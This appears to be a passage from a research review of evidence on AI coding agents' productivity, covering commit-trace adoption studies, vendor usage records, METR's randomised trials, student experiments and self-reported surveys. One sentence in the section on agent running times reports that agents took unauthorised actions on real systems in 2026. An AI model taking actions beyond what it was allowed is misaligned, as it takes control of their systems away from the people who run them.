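By 21 February 2026, 12.1 percent of the projects had agent files or mentioned them in their settings. Another 10.1 percent had only agent-assisted commits, for a total of 22.2 percent. About 39 percent of the projects with agent files showed no agent-assisted commits. The researchers' high estimate of 28.7 percent assumes that commit traces miss the same share of agent-using projects among those without such files.

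A single file or commit is enough to count as adoption. In projects with agent-assisted commits and at least ten commits since adoption, the median share of agent-assisted commits was only 6.7 percent. Adoption slowed in the autumn of 2025 and picked up sharply at the start of 2026, which fits developers' accounts of a change around then. But free time over Christmas could also explain the increase.

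The median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a commit without agent traces, and both kinds typically changed two files. In a sample of 790 Claude Code commits, 36 percent added features and 7 percent did routine maintenance. In an earlier study of human commits, 17 percent added features and 31 percent did routine maintenance. Part of the difference may arise because agents are most common in young projects, which need more new features, and because simpler bots already do some of the maintenance.

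This is weak evidence for the task claim, since 31 lines would easily fit in one chatbot answer. The sizes may also be inflated, because some teams combine a whole pull request into one commit, and Robbes and colleagues counted that commit as agent-assisted even if an agent wrote only part of it. The figures also don't compare agents with chatbots, because code pasted from ChatGPT counts as human work.

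The method misses developers who turn off the co-author line or commit the agent's changes themselves. Codex doesn't sign its commits, so Robbes and colleagues could identify its work only from pull requests or files. They also had no access to private code, and they suspect that companies use agents more than open-source projects do. On balance, they think they are more likely to have underestimated adoption than overestimated it. The traces don't show how closely a person supervised the agent, and the study didn't track whether the code lasted.

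### Programming in unfamiliar languages

A developer who starts producing software in a programming language they have never used is doing a different kind of work. This makes new languages a better test of the task claim than speed, since an agent can halve the time a developer needs for familiar work without changing the kind of work. Quispe and Xu (2026) applied this test to Claude Code in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*.

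In their model, a developer takes on a project only if its value v exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is T without an agent and D with one, the agent makes the difference when

D ≤ v < T.

Suppose a project in an unfamiliar language is worth 15 hours of a developer's time and would take 20 hours without an agent but 8 with one. The developer would then do it only with an agent. The model assumes that chatbots don't reduce the time such projects take, because a developer needs some knowledge of a language to read and adapt a chatbot's answer. That assumption is doubtful, since a chatbot can write working code in a language its user can barely read.

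Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub from January 2024 to April 2026, all of whom eventually made at least five commits with Claude Code. They dated adoption by each developer's first public commit with Claude's co-author line, and identified programming languages from the files each commit changed. They compared developers who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 with later adopters who hadn't started yet, leaving out anyone with visible signs of having used another agent first. ChatGPT and Copilot were available throughout, so gaining access to a chatbot can't explain the results.

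In the month of adoption, developers used 2.5 more programming languages than expected from the comparison, against an earlier average of 0.9 a month. They also started using 1.2 more new languages than expected, against a usual rate of 0.3 a month. A language counted as new if it had not appeared in their public work since January 2024. Two months later, developers were still using 0.7 more languages than expected, but were no longer starting new ones at an unusual rate. That 0.7 increase later faded towards zero.

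Some of the increase is automatic, because a developer's first Claude commit often introduces a new language. When Quispe and Xu removed the languages in that commit from each developer's whole record, the increase in new languages fell from 1.2 to 0.8. When they instead removed every commit that named Claude as co-author, it fell to 0.7. The remaining increase may come from developers editing the agent's code themselves, or from commits with uncredited help from Claude.

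The researchers claim only an association between adoption and new languages. A developer who has already decided to write something in Rust may install Claude Code for that reason, in which case the project caused the adoption. Activity rose in the month before adoption, which fits this explanation.

The averages are also misleading because months without public work count as zero, while the adoption month always contains at least one commit. In earlier months when these developers used any programming language, they used an average of 2.9, not far below the roughly 3.4 implied for the adoption month. Much of the apparent tripling may therefore be the difference between an active month and an average one. The researchers found no effect with false adoption dates a year earlier, but a false date can fall in a month without any work, so this test doesn't rule out that explanation. Among developers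 who had been active in at least half of the months before adoption, the increase in new languages was 0.7 instead of 1.2.

Some expansion probably remains, and it supports the practical version of the task claim, because chatbots had been available to these developers for more than two years. It doesn't support the strict version, because the study only shows which languages developers used, and they might have been able to use the same ones with a chatbot and enough patience. Both researchers also have ties to GitHub, which sells a competing agent.

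### Larger jobs and new kinds of user

The companies that sell agents can see requests as well as finished commits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to study requests to Codex. A language model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of sampled personal-account users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. For requests estimated to take more than one hour, the share rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent.

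The figures suggest that people are delegating larger jobs, but they don't measure whether Codex finished them. The share of users with at least one large request also rises when people use Codex more often. If one request in a hundred is that large, someone who makes two requests a month has a 2 percent chance of making a large one, and someone who makes thirty has a 26 percent chance. More frequent use could therefore produce the whole rise without any change in the typical request. The sample also covered only 0.1 percent of personal accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train on their data.

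OpenAI's records also allow a rough comparison with chatbots, because they cover ChatGPT too.

| Early June 2026 | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of the text generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The share of text overstates the shift, since an agent generates a lot of text while working through a job. The distinction between agents and chatbots also isn't sharp, since Codex used a tool in 60.3 percent of its turns and ChatGPT did so in 21.9 percent. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and received training on Codex. Their habits may show what people do when agent use is unlimited and encouraged, but they are weak evidence of demand elsewhere. The Next Web points out that no independent party has verified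 the figures.

Some of the new users are not programmers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), more than a quarter of what the company's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. A session counted as a success if a model read it and judged that the user had achieved their aim, with hard evidence such as a passing test or a commit.

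Knowledge of the subject mattered more than occupation. Novices at a task succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people at intermediate level or above. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing the programming language. These results suggest that agents make programming accessible to more people, but Anthropic has no matching figures for the same people using a chatbot and can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

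Over those seven months, fixing broken code also fell from 33 to 19 percent of sessions, while operating software, such as installing and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20 percent. Operating software differs more clearly from what chatbots do than writing code does, because a chatbot can only tell the user which commands to run.

### How long agents run, and who is watching

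Most agent work is still brief. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat from mid-January as many new users arrived.

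The rise was smooth across model releases, with no jump when Opus 4.5 appeared. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause and that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. If so, usage records are poor evidence of when capability jumped, because people's habits change more slowly than models do. A better model may also finish the same job sooner, which would hide some of the improvement.

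OpenAI measures total running time instead, adding up agents that work in parallel. On 11 June 2026, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. Johnston and colleagues found that at the 99th percentile, agents ran for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. That was 88 percent more than in early April. Running times outside OpenAI were much lower. At the 99th percentile, they grew by about 25 percent for business users and 50 percent for personal users during the study.

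Experienced users also supervise agents differently from beginners. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

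Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In the sessions that Anthropic later analysed, people still made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's figures on users cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out much of the unattended work that differs most from using a chatbot. In 2026, agents took unauthorised actions on real systems, which a text-only chatbot could not have done by itself.

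### AI-written code at Anthropic

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

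All three statements can be true because they measure different things. If engineers write as much code as before and Claude writes four times that amount, Claude's share is 80 percent, even though nobody has saved any time. The extra code may be valuable, or it may be work nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Leading research is a more demanding measure than writing code, but people still supervise the work Claude leads.

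Speeding up one part of a process also has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and an agent reduces that to zero, the project runs only 1.4 times as fast. If the 26 percent of research that Claude led had previously taken 26 percent of the time, eliminating that time would make the research 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, agents would have to eliminate half of the total time, which includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and judging the results. At least the lower end of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic sped up by 1.3 to 3 times is compatible with this.

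Anthropic reported these figures about itself and sells the product they describe. Its own models also rated how much of the research Claude led. The finding about pace is less favorable to Claude, though it may reassure people who worry about AI progress getting out of control.

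## Randomised trials of coding tools

Usage records can't show what the same people would have done without an agent. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use the tool, or on which tasks, so enthusiasm, skill and the difficulty of the work should be roughly equal between the groups. If the groups are large enough, the remaining difference in results comes from the tool.

Researchers can randomise developers or tasks. Randomising developers requires many participants, because some developers are much faster than others and that variation can hide the tool's effect. Randomising tasks lets each developer work both with and without the tool, so a small group may be enough. But developers who have to switch back and forth can't reorganise a whole working week around the tool, and agents may help most when developers can do that.

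Researchers who run a randomised trial still have to choose what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, but a typical study used only five. A trial's result also applies only to the people, tasks and tools in it, and the tools go out of date quickly.

### The Copilot trials

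The best-known early trials tested autocomplete. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The group with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. *Dear Diary* (2024), a later workplace trial, reports that the Copilot study sampled 95 professional programmers in the spring of 2022. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task also suited the tool, because simple web servers are common in the code that models learn from, and the participants could see the tests they had to pass.

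In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three trials of developers doing their normal work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A random subset of the 4,867 developers got an assistant that suggested code completions. Their output rose by 26 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 6 and 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained more, according to the literature review in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

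The second trial used real tasks but measured output by the number of pull requests, which can rise without any more work getting done if developers split their changes into smaller pieces. The first trial avoided this problem by using a fixed task, but that task was artificial.

Most later experiments have also found that AI speeds up work, but *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, notes a few that found no significant difference or found that people spent a lot of time checking the AI's output.

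### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used real tasks and a fixed measure. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

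Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, each meant to take about two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers described the tasks before this assignment, they couldn't inflate the measured benefit of AI by splitting one job into several when they used it. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any corrections after review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

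On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, using its agent on 55 percent of these tasks and its chat on 48 percent, and they had autocomplete on for the vast majority. The trial therefore tested a mixture of agent, chat and autocomplete, and its results don't show which of them helped or hurt.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

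log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else. Using logarithms makes the effect a percentage instead of a number of minutes, and e^β − 1 is the change in time due to AI. The forecast corrects for luck in the coin flips. Tasks with AI took 34 percent longer in the raw averages, but they also happened to be slightly harder. With the correction, they took 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

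The developers had expected AI to save them time. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, their forecasts imply 76 minutes with it, and their estimates after the trial imply 80. The measured figure was 119 minutes. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

Despite this perception gap, the developers were fairly good at forecasting how long individual tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the developers had no direct way to notice that AI was slowing them down.

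### Why the tools slowed people down

The developers could have stopped using AI whenever it didn't help, so in theory it should not have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues think the developers kept using it because of their misplaced optimism about it. The researchers considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten.

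Besides optimism, the likely causes were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unwritten knowledge that the model lacked, and unreliable output. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and over half said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded that work and solved the problem by hand.

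In the screen recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for answers (4 percent of the time) and reviewed or cleaned up the output (9 percent). They also spent somewhat more time doing nothing visible on screen.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well. When one developer had to use an unfamiliar feature of the version-control software Git, he estimated that AI saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues therefore warn that the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. They also caution that the trial was too small to establish with confidence what caused the slowdown.

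Several checks addressed the possibility that the design itself had produced the slowdown:

| Possible problem | Check | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Include only developers who used a similar editor without AI | 24% |
| Developers failed to finish some tasks | Include only developers with no accidental dropouts | 21% |
| Developers misreported their time | Use the length of the screen recordings | 25% |
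| Some tasks had no review time yet | Assume an extreme difference in either direction | 14% or 23% |

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that most of the developers were new to Cursor, since only 44 percent had used it before. METR gave them training and found no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of use. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of experience was about 25 percent faster with AI, which could suggest that experienced users benefit. But after publication, a second developer told METR that he had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks brought the estimated effect for experienced users to roughly zero, though two developers are too few to settle whether such users benefit.

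The sample is the weakest part of the trial. The main confidence interval treats the tasks as independent, although they came from only 16 developers. When Becker and colleagues resampled the developers as well as the tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. Its lower end was already a slowdown of only 2 percent, so the data don't rule out no effect, but they make the 20 percent time saving that the developers believed in very unlikely.

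Another possibility is that AI made the work slower but better. Developers wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily more useful. Developers who said AI had led them to do more on each task were also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. People may also accept slower work because it takes less effort. The developers disagreed about whether AI made the work easier, but 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial.

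For claims about late 2025, the most important objection is that the tools have improved since the trial. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before agents such as Claude Code were in wide use. The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools did not speed up experts on code they knew well, and that experts can be badly wrong about whether the tools speed them up. It is not evidence against the claim that agents started to work in November 2025.

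### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases, including smaller and newer ones. In an update published in February, METR (2026) reported the change in the time that tasks took when AI was allowed:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
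|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates have moved towards a speed gain, but both new intervals include zero. The change in task time from +19 to −18 percent may not come only from better tools, since six of the original developers weren't in the new trial and the other ten had more practice. The trial started three months before Opus 4.5 was released in November, and METR doesn't separate earlier tasks from later ones, so the figures can't show whether anything changed that month.

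METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because of a selection effect. A growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to join. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

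An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose all tasks take the same time by hand, and AI saves 5 percent of that time on 70 percent of tasks and 80 percent on the rest. The true average saving is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 80 = 27.5 percent. If developers withhold half of the tasks with large savings, 85 of every 100 tasks remain, and the average saving in the trial is (70 × 5 + 15 × 80) / 85, or about 18 percent.

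| Share of high-saving tasks withheld | Saving the trial reports |
|---|---|
| none | 27.5% |
| half | 18.2% |
| three quarters | 12.3% |
| all | 5.0% |

Random assignment can't correct the bias from withheld tasks, because it only applies to tasks that developers submit. METR's equation averages logarithms, so it would give higher figures (about 40 percent with nothing withheld and 28 percent with half withheld), but the bias would be about as large.

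The bias METR describes depends on developers knowing which tasks AI will speed up, but the first trial found that they could be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. If they had withheld tasks based on guesses unrelated to the actual speedup, the remaining tasks would have the same mix as before, and the trial's estimate would still be 27.5 percent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) is an outside analysis of data that METR published. It found that AI saved 12 percent of the time on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, compared with 5 percent on the rest. Developers' predictions therefore seem to contain some information about the actual saving, but not much. The overall saving was 6 percent, and the developer who benefited most saved about 25 percent.

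TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains. This raised the overall saving to 20 percent. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI and gave no intervals, so 20 percent is an illustration and not a best guess. Nobody knows how the missing tasks compare with the ones in the data. If agents save 90 percent of the time on some jobs but developers never submit those jobs, this kind of adjustment cannot detect the savings.

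Running several agents at once also made it harder to measure the time saved. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand. An agent also needs 40 minutes, but the developer spends only 10 of them giving instructions and checking the result, and works on something else for the other 30. The saving is zero if the developer reports the elapsed time and 75 percent if they report only the 10 minutes they spent on the task. Some participants told METR they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

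Other developers said they now chose different kinds of task because of agents, or that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. In those cases, the gain in value could be larger or smaller than even a perfectly measured gain in speed. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) refers more confidently to "material acceleration", but the more cautious wording fits the confidence intervals better.

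METR's ideas for a better trial all have drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade reluctant developers to join, but would be expensive. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding any, but the tasks would be artificial, as in the Copilot experiment. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also reduce withholding, but people who rely on agents would be even less willing to risk a long period without them. METR also planned to use questionnaires and records of developers' work, but neither uses random assignment to guard against bias.

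### Agents compared with Copilot

Both METR trials compare AI with no AI. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with the older form of AI help, which is more relevant to whether agents are something new. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used an agent worked on problems with Copilot and with OpenHands, an open-source agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on two problems of the same type.

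The problems involved fixing a bug or adding a feature in an existing codebase, or collecting and analysing data from the web. Copilot offered autocomplete and a chat window with a choice of models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenHands used. Most of the difference between the two tools should therefore come from the harness.

The students solved 25 percent of the problems with Copilot (about 5 of 20) and 60 percent with the agent (about 12 of 20; p = 0.02). Nobody solved the data problems with Copilot. Much of the agent's advantage came from doing chores, such as installing the right version of Python, that the students had to do themselves when using Copilot.

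Among students who solved the problem, those using the agent spent 12.5 minutes of their own time on it, compared with 25.1 minutes for those using Copilot. But the agent's figure leaves out the time students spent waiting while it worked. Including that wait, the average is 27.9 minutes, so the agent saved effort without making the work faster. The comparison is also based on very few successful attempts with Copilot.

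This is direct experimental support for the practical version of the task claim, at least with a 40-minute limit. It doesn't support the strict version, since a student with a chatbot and an afternoon might have solved the same problems. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing agents could not solve alone, so the students probably contributed too. Three of the four researchers have ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

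The result is compatible with METR's first trial, even though the two trials reached different results in the same months with some of the same models. The students were working on unfamiliar code, where METR's developers also found AI most useful. The agent was also compared with Copilot instead of no AI, and an agent can be faster than Copilot but slower than an expert working alone.

The students felt that the agent let them do new things and took less mental effort, but 55 percent said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and many preferred to keep using Copilot.

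### Effects on understanding

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested whether people understand the code that an agent writes for them. They had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the files or a chatbot. Both used GPT-4.1, which was then more than a year old.

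The chatbot was much weaker than an ordinary one. It had no access to the student's code, answered only questions about syntax, and gave generic snippets of at most five lines. It was meant to make students write the code themselves, so the trial mostly compares an agent with programming by hand. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

They then answered questions about their own code without being able to look at it. Cohen's d is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

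| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the second question, so students who had used the agent could barely recognise the code they had just submitted. The question partly tests memory, and someone who didn't write the code has less to remember. The gap on the third question is more worrying, because a developer who doesn't know what a function is for will struggle to maintain it. But the groups did equally well on the last question, about how the program would behave.

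Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent scored 4 percentage points higher, but the uncertainty interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 higher. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent's better starting code raised these students' scores by about 18 points, while their weaker understanding of the code lowered them by about 20. Their model attributes the rest of the difference to other effects. This breakdown is less certain than the overall result because the researchers randomised who got the agent, but not how well each student understood the code.

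The students were working for course credit on a game they would never have to maintain, and they didn't know they would be questioned about it afterwards. A professional who is responsible for the code would have more reason to read it. The students judged their own understanding fairly well. Those who said they understood their code tended to score higher, and the agent users knew they understood less. They still preferred the agent to the chatbot, though most wanted to be able to switch between the two.

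## Surveys and self-estimates of productivity

Surveys are easier to run than randomised trials, which need developers who will do some of their work without AI. By early 2026, many refused to do so. When surveys ask how much AI helps, the answers are mostly favourable. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked practitioners how long an eight-hour job would take them with AI. About 43 percent said four hours, 27 percent said two and 26 percent said six. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and each time 69 percent said they spent less time overall on six development tasks. Of the six, only code review did not seem to take less time.

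In *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, the highest estimates of productivity gains come from self-reports and vendors, and the lowest come from independent measurements. The extremes are about 70 percentage points apart, but they come from different people doing different work, so bias in self-reports explains only part of the gap.

### Why sincere estimates go wrong

Someone who says that AI doubled their output last month has to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, based on memories of other work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

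People may also mistake less effort for less time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 simple tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group of 401 American adults predicted how long the tasks would take, and another 836 did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The first group expected the chatbot to save 68.5 seconds per task. In practice, it made no overall difference to completion times, but people who used it reported less mental effort. Predictions for unaided work were accurate, so the error was in the predictions for work with the chatbot. Yu and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the time saved because the work feels easier. However, the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks in the study, so it doesn't test that explanation directly.

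In a second paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), the same group found that people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. People who had just done two tasks with AI were more mistaken about its speed than people who had done them without it, and more likely to choose it for the next task. All these tasks took less than five minutes by hand, and writing the request took more than half of the time with AI. The size of the error is therefore weak evidence of how much people misjudge the time saved by an agent that works for an hour.

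Some of the time saved may just be work shifted to a later stage or to someone else. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) distinguishes a "stopwatch view", which times one task with and without the tool, from a "ledger view", which compares the two workflows up to the point where someone uses the result. A developer who finishes an hour early but leaves a colleague two hours of corrections has saved time only on the stopwatch view, and may never hear about the corrections.

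Survey questions can also introduce errors. Wittig and Mailach point out that a positively worded item can hide harm. A developer whom AI slows down can only disagree with the statement "AI makes me more productive", which is the same answer a developer who notices no effect would give. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for a time estimate. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86 percent were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60 percent thought it saved them less than an hour a week.

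Self-estimates can also be too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that participants in the first Copilot trial estimated their gain at about 35 percent but had finished 56 percent faster. Their task was short and self-contained, unlike the work in METR's trial.

### Speed and value

Even a perfect estimate of time saved can mislead, because AI changes which tasks people do. A speed gain is how much less time someone's tasks took because of AI, while a value gain is how much more worthwhile work they delivered.

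Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. She would not have built it without AI, and AI doesn't speed up anything else she does. Her week's tasks would have taken 49 hours without AI, so her speed gain is 49/40, or 1.23x. But the dashboard took an hour away from her ordinary work. If it is worth as much as two hours of that work, she delivered 41 hours' worth, a value gain of 1.03x. If it is worth half an hour, she delivered slightly less than she would have without AI.

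The difference grows as such extras fill more of the week:

| Hours a week on extras | Speed gain | Value gain if each is worth two hours | Value gain if each is worth half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23x | 1.03x | 0.99x |
| 4 | 1.90x | 1.10x | 0.95x |
| 10 | 3.25x | 1.25x | 0.88x |

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people do only because AI has made them take so little effort. Someone who spends a quarter of the week on such tasks can truthfully report working three times as fast while delivering only 25 percent more.

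The note also shows how the measures relate. Let b be the hours a task takes before AI and a the hours it takes with AI. Let m be how often the person did the task before AI and n how often they do it now. Adding up over all tasks,

gain on old tasks = Σ(b·m) / Σ(a·m)

gain on new tasks = Σ(b·n) / Σ(a·n)

The gain in value lies between the estimates based on the old and new mixes of work. The old mix leaves out the benefit of shifting time towards work that AI does well, while the new mix counts as saved some hours that nobody would have spent without AI.

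In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, and each item takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The old mix of four documents and four pull requests now takes six hours instead of eight, a speed gain of 33 percent. The new mix of four documents and eight pull requests takes eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, a speed gain of 50 percent. If the value of the day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41 percent. If a pull request instead takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the gains are 67 percent on the old mix, 200 percent on the new mix and 124 percent in value. As AI gets better at some tasks, a speed gain becomes a poorer measure of the gain in value.

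The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The researcher whose dashboards are worth half an hour each chose her tasks badly, so her value gain is lower than even her 1x gain on old tasks.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR tried to measure gains in both speed and value by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest groups were academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87) and researchers (71). Respondents answered one question about speed and three about value. One of the value questions was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

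The median speed gain was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher than the value gains but was surprised that the difference wasn't larger. In its example, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The website alone brings the academic's speed gain to 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if it has little value.

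The sample is not representative. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire. About 70 percent of respondents were paid, on average $200, which may have drawn some less interested people. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code.

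METR checked each person's answers for consistency. It flagged problems such as shares of working hours that added up to far more than 100 percent, or claims to have used agents for longer than language models. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents who had many flags. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, but two questions that should have given nearly the same result gave noticeably different ones. These checks can catch careless answers, but not errors that are consistent across a person's answers.

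METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of salary. When OpenAI's researchers were asked a similar question about a three-month period, they said 30 percent of their team's computing power. These answers show that people value the tools, but nobody actually had to give anything up. METR considers its own figure weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries and partly because employers get much of the benefit.

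METR's staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the perception gap. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean the other groups' answers are too high.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could check public work by two of them and was confident that they had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was more a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. Seven extreme answers barely affect a median, so the review casts more doubt on stories of tenfold gains than on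 the typical answer of 2x or less.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Transcripts of coding sessions could replace some of the guesswork in self-estimates. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. METR used GPT-5 to estimate, from shortened transcripts, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. A METR researcher divided that estimate by the time the staff spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

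The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, for several reasons:

- Staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help. Four hours of coding at 4x and four hours of meetings at 1x make a gain of only 2.5x for the day.
- Some of the work was optional. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, 3.5 would not have existed without AI, and they made up about 47 percent of the estimated time by hand.
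- Staff specialise in their tasks, so they would have needed less time than a generic experienced engineer.
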